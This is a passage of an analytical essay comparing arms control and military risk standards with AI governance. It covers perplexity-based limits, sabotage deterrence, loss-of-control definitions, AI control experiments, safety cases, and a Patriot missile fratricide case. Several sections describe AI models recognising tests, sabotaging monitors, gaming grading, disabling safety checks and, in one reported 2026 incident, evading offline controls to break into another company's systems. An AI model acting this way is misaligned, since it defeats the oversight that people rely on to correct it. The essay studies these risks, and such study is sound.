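- **Restricting computing power.** Governments could track or limit the specialised chips that developers use to train the largest models.

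In AI, chips are the closest equivalent to missiles as something a treaty can count. Few firms can make the most advanced ones, and because a cheat would need thousands, even leaky controls help. But the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling. Lamberth and Scharre report that for a given level of image recognition it halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a fall of about four-thousandfold. A fixed cap on chips would therefore permit better models every year. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked onto an internet forum in 2023.

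### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring something closer to a model's ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a measure that all developers could compare, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity a much better measure than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

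Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. Researchers usually report the average itself, called the loss. A lower loss, and so a lower perplexity, means better predictions. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

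Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the general idea of companies agreeing on limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

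Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out his reasons.

One problem with a limit on loss is that loss captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes that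 in OpenAI's published figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, a measure calculated from loss.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary English badly and so comply with the limit. They still favour the proposal as one measure among several, and consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

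He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Arms control has a similar problem whenever a treaty caps one weapon and spending shifts to another. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

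Cold War negotiators also used proxies. Several treaties limited whole classes of missiles because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. That worked because missiles are expensive and hard to disguise as something else. Perplexity is a poor proxy if disguising it takes no effort, though it may still be useful among companies that want to slow down and mainly need to know whether the others have done so.

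Someone also has to measure the models. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A neutral body could reduce both problems by keeping a secret test text and scoring every model per character, but it would still have to trust companies not to handicap their models.

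Governments have long hesitated over inspections because the openness that reassures a rival may also help it. AI companies now have the same difficulty. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This resembles stationing inspectors at a missile plant, except that the company invites the evaluators and can set the terms.

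### "Arms race"

When the companies talk about limits, they assume they are in a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military competition in AI is not an arms race in the usual academic sense. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two comparable rivals must both raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also argued that AI is not a weapon but a general-purpose technology like electricity.

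The result of the spending test is less clear now. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below the rate he counts as an arms race. In January 2026 President Trump called for a US defence budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, up from about $1 trillion. That would be growth at an arms race rate, but AI accounts for only part of it. The largest sums for AI are private. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan, in 2025, though Dodge and Hochberg (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that spending on it has lagged far behind.

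Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which describes how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. He feared that states would automate more and more decisions to keep pace with one another until war moved too fast for people to direct. Stock exchanges faced a milder version of this problem when automated trading caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but states have no regulator above them that could impose a similar halt.

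He also worried that fear of falling behind would lead armies to skimp on testing. This can happen even without a close rival. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the American programme to develop the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

The competition since 2021 supports Scharre's concern about haste better than his objection to the term "arms race". OpenAI published figures that help its competitors because it considered shared safety measures urgent, and it would have had little need to do so if it had felt free to slow down alone. The term still matters because it suggests a remedy. Planners usually treat an arms race as a reason to hurry, while many arms control specialists think of the naval race between Britain and Germany before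 1914 and see a reason to negotiate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

"Assured destruction" also has an AI version. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and could go as far as physical strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. They thought the great powers were already in roughly this position, and recommended making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities.

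Deterrence specialists quickly challenged the comparison. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued that MAIM works quite differently from mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. MAIM requires a state to attack first, possibly against a nuclear-armed target, to prevent something that has not happened yet.

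The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state can see a missile launch but may miss an advance in algorithms. It might act too late, or bomb a data centre over a breakthrough that never occurred.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that monitoring need not be perfect, since large data centres are visible and information leaks from companies with thousands of employees. They also said that deterrence does not require exact red lines, and that governments have lived with vague ones before. They considered the alternatives worse, because a state that renounced sabotage would have to trust its rivals to show restraint.

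The reply answers the demand for perfect information but is less convincing on stability. Sabotage works best before the rival has finished training its model and copied it elsewhere, so a government that is unsure how far the rival has got has a reason to act sooner. This is the reciprocal fear Schelling described, which second-strike forces were meant to calm. MAIM also has no equivalent of McNamara's table. Nobody has said how much damage would make a state give up, and a state can rebuild a data centre. Fuller disclosure might not help either. A rival that saw a published loss curve drop sharply could be reassured that it understood the situation, or could decide that the time to strike had come.

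Fujimoto and Benz describe MAIM as a prominent example of military AI arms control. By Lamberth and Scharre's definition, MAIM would count only if states had agreed, at least tacitly, on when sabotage was legitimate. Two people could therefore both support "AI arms control" while one wanted a treaty with inspectors and the other wanted a credible threat to sabotage data centres.

### The 2026 argument over AI arms control

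At the International Conference on Machine Learning, Fujimoto and Benz called for AI researchers to help lead arms control, basing their case on its record of reducing catastrophic risks. They want research into counting the computing power in military AI, and suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger there than in AI generally. They propose experiments to check this untested hypothesis. They also suggest that a state might sensibly insist that its enemy keep people in charge of weapons, since even hostile officers may be safer than a machine with no compassion.

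Fujimoto and Benz concede a good deal to the sceptics. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses and involves many private organisations. Fujimoto and Benz expect AI to be harder still. Where agreement is too risky for now, they recommend that states proceed cautiously and keep talking.

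Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group in Virginia, think that talks with China would be harmful. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record under later agreements. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and slowing everyone would help it catch up. In their view, AI can't be counted and capped, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

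History partly supports them. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had intrusive inspections, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, and withdrew in 2019. Inspection seems to have made cheating harder and slower, but not impossible. Whether that is enough depends on how much a cheat could gain before anyone noticed, and with fast-moving AI that could be a great deal.

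Fujimoto and Benz's point about China's position is stronger than their point about its character. A state in the lead rarely wants limits, and one that is behind has an obvious motive to propose them. In their account of the nuclear age, the United States first tried to lock in its lead by building more weapons, and arms control began only after that lead had largely disappeared. If AI follows the same pattern, an agreement may have to wait until neither side expects to win, or until both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

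Instead of agreements, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the inputs to AI, including chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and skilled people. They cite estimates that these chokepoints will last five to ten years. They also document serious gaps in the existing controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services.

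Dodge and Hochberg present these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement, but the leaks are in export controls, the policy they prefer. Lamberth and Scharre also support export controls, and they think chip tracking could help with both restrictions and agreements. If the United States could track every advanced chip it exported, it would have much of the count that a treaty needs. It would still lack a count of the chips China makes for itself, which only inspectors with Beijing's permission could see.

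## How AI safety researchers define risk, acceptable loss and control

Military planners and arms control specialists both expect to learn from failure. An official who accepted a risk can read the accident reports and reconsider, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis showed them how slowly their messages travelled. AI safety researchers worry most about failures that would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

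### Failures without a second try

Averages are useful for measuring harms that a society survives. If a weapon has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, the army should expect about one such accident over a century, and its engineers can fix the cause. If an event that ends civilisation has the same 1% chance each year, humanity has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through the century, and it cannot recover if the event happens.

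Trial and error also fails if the system works against the people testing it. An inspector who passes a bridge can assume it will carry the same load the next day. But some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use, and a model with a goal of its own would have a reason to behave well until the test ended.

Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that a new model would sabotage its monitoring if it could get away with it. They run 1,000 tests, and the model passes them all. If such a model would fail even 1% of the tests, this result practically rules out sabotage. But if such a model can recognise the tests, it would also pass all 1,000, so the engineers should still put the chance at 5%.

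This is the strongest argument for treating advanced AI differently from other machines, but it doesn't settle policy. It applies only to systems that could do irreparable harm, and people disagree about how close those are. Weaker systems may fail first, and their makers may learn from those failures. The argument can also support opposite conclusions, since a government that thinks a rival's AI could end the world may decide to build its own first.

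### Catastrophic and existential

AI safety researchers usually use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is a threat that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct early or that its potential will be permanently and drastically destroyed. A war that killed four billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might, even if it killed few people.

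"Catastrophic" has no settled meaning. OpenAI alone uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's own rulebook, covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to comply with new laws, covers "systemic" risks, a term that includes both the catastrophic risks in California's AI law and the systemic risks in the EU's. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the second framework's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. California's law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

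| Term | Where it applies | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | MIL-STD-882E | One death, or a $10 million loss |
| Catastrophic | California's AI law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Severe harm | OpenAI's own rulebook | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Catastrophe | CNAS primer | An event that a state can't at first manage |
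| Existential | Bostrom | Extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects |

An AI accident that killed 100 people would be catastrophic under California's law but too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's rules.

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The phrase also appears in California's law and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), legislators adopted it before anyone had agreed on what it covered.

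Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions include faults in today's systems while others require a superintelligence. It drew 12 concrete scenarios from them and compared the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scenarios fell into three bands:

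- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national-level event by the economic threshold that American agencies use.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, ending in human extinction.

These bands are more useful than a single phrase because a company that reports a "loss of control incident" can now say which kind it was. But they leave out an outcome that many safety researchers fear, in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines that run their economy. This outcome would not be Bounded, because the harm would be permanent, or Strict, because humanity would not be extinct. Bostrom's definition would include it.

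Control can fail in two ways. One is misalignment. For example, a model rewarded for finishing tasks quickly might switch off a safety check that slows it down. The other is what Apollo Research calls a pure malfunction, which can happen even in a perfectly aligned system. For example, a logistics program might misread a corrupted file and cancel every fuel delivery to a front.

Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, resources and access that a single trigger could cause a Bounded or Strict event. People could create this state deliberately, by giving capable systems more access because doing so saves money or helps them beat a rival, or a system could gain the access by exploiting weaknesses. From then on, each upgrade or new use would bring another chance of serious failure. Staying safe would require every such system to avoid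 all serious failures for its whole service life, which no complex technology has done.

Apollo's advice is to delay reaching that state, and it concentrates on what people can already adjust:

- **Deployment context:** where the system works and what a failure there could set off.
- **Affordances:** what the system is able to do.
- **Permissions:** what it may do without asking.

An army that used a model to order spare parts would check whether the purchasing system connected to anything more dangerous, remove any tools the model didn't need, and cap what the model could spend without a signature. A military planner would find these precautions ordinary, but Apollo's reason for them is unusual. It wants the limits in place even if nobody can tell whether the model would ever misbehave.

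Researchers use "AI control" to mean safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. In a 2023 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research, GPT-4 wrote computer code while a weaker, trusted model and a few people checked it for flaws. A team then played a treacherous GPT-4 and tried to get hidden flaws past the checks. The researchers did not believe that GPT-4 was plotting anything. Armed forces take a similar attitude to nuclear weapons, which no officer may handle alone, however loyal.

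### Where the probabilities come from

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

A "high" chance could mean 20% or 80%. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit, and the chance of a takeover that killed most people at about 11%. He warned readers not to take the precise figures seriously, but they show that he distinguished takeover from extinction.

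Some people reach a number by breaking the story into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six claims, each on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Aligned versions will be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (40%).
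4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in damaging ways (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%. Doubling the two 40% figures would raise the result to about 21%, and Carlsmith soon raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The method lets a critic point to the step that looks wrong, but it doesn't make the answer accurate.

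Survey estimates of AI risk are hard to interpret. In a large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Either the two groups differed or, more probably, the second question's wording made the danger more vivid.

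A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions. The median specialist estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Months of debate hardly changed either group's estimates.

These figures are judgements about an event that has never happened, unlike a drone's error rate, which can be measured on a firing range. A planner therefore has good reason not to enter them in a risk matrix. But they come from informed people, and even the lowest is high by the standards of other technologies, as the nuclear comparison below shows.

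### Acceptable loss in the companies' frameworks

AI companies set the thresholds in their safety policies by capability because they can test what a model is able to do, but nobody can calculate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies share several features, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

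OpenAI's rulebook has two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could open up new ways. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

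OpenAI's rulebook uses the word "sufficiently" where a nuclear licence would use a number. It also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the amount of risk OpenAI accepts may depend on what a rival does.

The thresholds can still have consequences. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed two weeks later that it was. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety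 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September the company held back a version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Outsiders can learn from this that OpenAI has a threshold and will sometimes act on it, but not how many people Astra might have harmed or how likely that harm was, because the Critical threshold describes only what the model can do. It identifies what the engineers call a hazard, and people must still judge the risk.

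The Frontier Governance Framework is closer to a legal filing than the older rulebook, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its foundation. The newer document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to released models and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. Its threshold for harm is 50 deaths, compared with thousands in the older rulebook. But defining a catastrophe as 50 deaths does not settle whether a one in a thousand chance of causing one is acceptable.

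Practice also varies between companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall safety grade and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its reviewers identified the industry's move into military work as a source of harm.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues that AI companies should calculate and publish the chance of losing control of a highly capable system. He calls this the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who reportedly said that he would have stopped work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues tried a first step toward such an estimate by having AI models of different strengths compete in games that stood in for oversight. When the overseer was 400 points weaker on the Elo scale used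 to rate chess players, it won 52% of debates but only 9% of war games.

Those results are far from establishing a probability of catastrophe. The three-in-a-million figure is also doubtful, because the physicist Hans Bethe, who had checked the calculations, later disputed the story. The proposal is still useful because a company following it would have to state what it would refuse to accept.

### The objection from safety engineering

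Khlaaf and Myers West think the problem is worse than missing numbers, because AI companies and safety organisations use borrowed terms without the guarantees those terms imply in engineering.

In engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that in AI the word has come to mean alignment, or the absence of dangerous capabilities. Neither is defined for a particular setting. For example, a model aligned with its users' wishes can still mistranslate an intercepted phone call and put a family on a target list.

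A safety case, in the traditional sense, is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators may rely on it when they approve the system. A separate analysis of how much risk society will bear first sets the safety target, and the case then has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for describing a safety case as something that helps to set the target, which would make it hard for the case to fail. They also criticise company claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has defined such a catastrophe or said how unlikely it has to be.

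They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming", whose change of meaning the first section described. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, access to GPT-4o for several months before releasing it. That was a serious effort to find harmful outputs, but an army would learn little from it about whether the model could pick out a mortar crew in a radio intercept. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular design for particular conditions rather than vehicles in general.

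Officials who manage risk in a defence ministry are used to safety cases for aircraft, which list hazards, analyse how faults combine and define the operating environment. If a supplier gives them a safety case that rests on general tests of a chatbot, they may approve a system with what Khlaaf and Myers West call "a veneer of safety". The two researchers think American defence officials have already made this mistake to some extent, by evaluating general-purpose models for broad capabilities when they should have tested fitness for a specific job.

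Their political objection is about who sets the acceptable level of risk. Setting it means setting an acceptable number of deaths, and they want legislatures, courts and civil society to do that. They accuse companies of taking over the decision and using fears of China and of speculative existential dangers to justify moving fast. Safety researchers who want AI development to slow down would object to being grouped with those companies.

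### Starr's numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr's approach as an example of how to handle risk properly. In his approach, risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. He held that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others.

Starr also distinguished individual risk, now usually defined as the chance that one person dies in a given year, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. He thought that autocracies and armed forces leaned towards societal risk, while democracies used a mixture. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same leaning towards societal risk in American AI policy.

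The distinction between individual and societal risk matters a great deal for AI, though partly in a way that weakens their argument. A one in a million chance each year of human extinction would add only one in a million to each person's annual risk of death, which is less than many people accept by driving. Only a limit on societal risk would reflect that the deaths would all happen at once and leave nobody alive. Concern about such events is not a sign of autocracy, and American nuclear regulators set goals for both kinds of risk.

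Starr's figures, as Khlaaf and Myers West quote them, contain an error. His upper limit for a nuclear plant, 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, correctly converts to 100 deaths per million people. They give his design target as 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 deaths per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million and 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷.

They copied the mismatch accurately. Starr (1981), *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives both figures in the abstract, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, repeats them. The exponent is probably right, because Starr called the target about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which he elsewhere put at about one in a million a year, and a hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸. Solomon and Nelson also read it that way in their 1982 study for RAND, *An Evaluation of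 Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*.

The correction makes Starr a less convenient model because it puts his limit and his target 10,000 times apart. Solomon and Nelson thought so wide a gap might hide any benefit of having a number. They compared about 90 proposed criteria for nuclear safety and found little consensus. Proposals for the risk to a plant's neighbours ran from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ a year, exactly the span between Starr's two figures.

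Starr was also not a neutral expert. He worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and according to the NRC history, his approach relied heavily on the industry's financial interest in not wrecking its own plants.

The commission then consulted the public, holding workshops in 1981 with industry, universities and public interest groups and inviting comments on a draft in 1982. It tried out a revised version from 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. Under the 1983 version, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in other accidents. Roughly one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the added risk should be no more than about one in 2 million a year.

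Starr's upper limit and the commission's goal give a way to judge the forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, is about one in 20,000 a year for every person alive. That is half of Starr's limit, but about 100 times what the commission's goal allows a power plant to impose on people who live beside it, and the superforecasters were the least worried group in the tournament. The comparison is rough, since judgements about AI are much less reliable than accident records, but the superforecasters' estimate would have to be about 100 times too high for the risk to meet the commission's goal.

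### Safety integrity levels

Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of a usable threshold. Engineers use SILs to rate a protective function, such as a valve that shuts when pressure gets too high, by how often it may fail when needed. The last column of the table adds how many tests in a row without a failure would give 95% confidence of reaching each level.

| Level | Failures when needed | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Failure-free tests needed |
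|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 30,000 |

Suppose that without protection a boiler would burst and kill someone once in 10 years, and that society will tolerate one such death in 50,000 years. A safety valve would have to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it needs a safety integrity level (SIL) of 3. Nobody can choose the level sensibly until someone has decided what risk is tolerable.

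A company could in principle rate the software that monitors its models for escape attempts in the same way. Computers can run 30,000 tests overnight, but the tests count only if they resemble the real demands on the software. Those demands would come from a model that, unlike pressure in a boiler, might recognise a test, look for weak points in the software, or try something nobody had thought of.

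### How much of the objection survives

Safety researchers can reply that the older methods assume that a machine has a known use and does not adapt to its tests. Frontier models have thousands of uses, and their makers learn about many of them after release. The nuclear precedent supports this reply in one respect. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk, and a model working against its overseers is much more like a saboteur than a faulty pump.

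MIL-STD-882E similarly sorts software into categories without using a failure probability, so Khlaaf and Myers West are too quick to treat a missing probability as a departure from military practice. OpenAI's capability levels resemble these categories but are cruder, because they don't account for where the model will operate.

Engineers can partly address this by writing "defeaters" into a safety case. A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might be wrong, which the rest of the case has to rebut. For example, the claim "the monitor caught every attempt in testing" would have the defeater "the model may have known it was a test". Traditional safety cases can thus express the safety researchers' main worry but can't resolve it, and engineers might have to leave that defeater unrebutted to be honest.

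The worry that a model may undermine safety measures has become harder to dismiss as speculative since 2025. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around controls meant to keep it offline and broke into another company's systems. Whatever its cause, this incident is a documented example of the hazard, and a later section examines it.

The complaint about the term "safety case" has partly succeeded. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. OpenAI is therefore not presenting its safety documents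 as equivalent to an aircraft certificate, but a ministry that buys the model may still drop the caveat.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the main protection changes with the stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff use a model, it has access to the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and automatic filters. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

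A real safety case for training looks achievable because a sealed research environment is a defined operating setting. Public release of a general-purpose model has no such limits, so Khlaaf and Myers West are right that at that stage, and especially in military use, general evidence cannot replace a safety case for the specific task.

"Red-teaming" has moved back towards its older meaning of a staged attack on a defence. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the company's own containment. The objection to the term still applies where it means only provoking a chatbot into bad answers.

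Who decides how much risk is acceptable has changed least. In November OpenAI began letting outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This partly answers the complaint that independent scrutiny was missing, but the assessors judge the evidence and do not set the tolerance. California's legislators have defined a catastrophe without saying how likely one may be. A users' representative must agree before the Pentagon accepts a High risk. OpenAI's rulebook gives the public no similar representative, so the company's leaders decide what "sufficiently minimized" means for people who will never see the file.

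## How much loss is acceptable: one weapon judged by three standards

When American and allied forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, they brought about 60 batteries of Patriot, an American air defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The batteries' main job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, judged in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that they did this well. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But they also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

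The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into its loss. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's coded query, had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators couldn't see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the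 software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* named as Lieutenant Nathan White.

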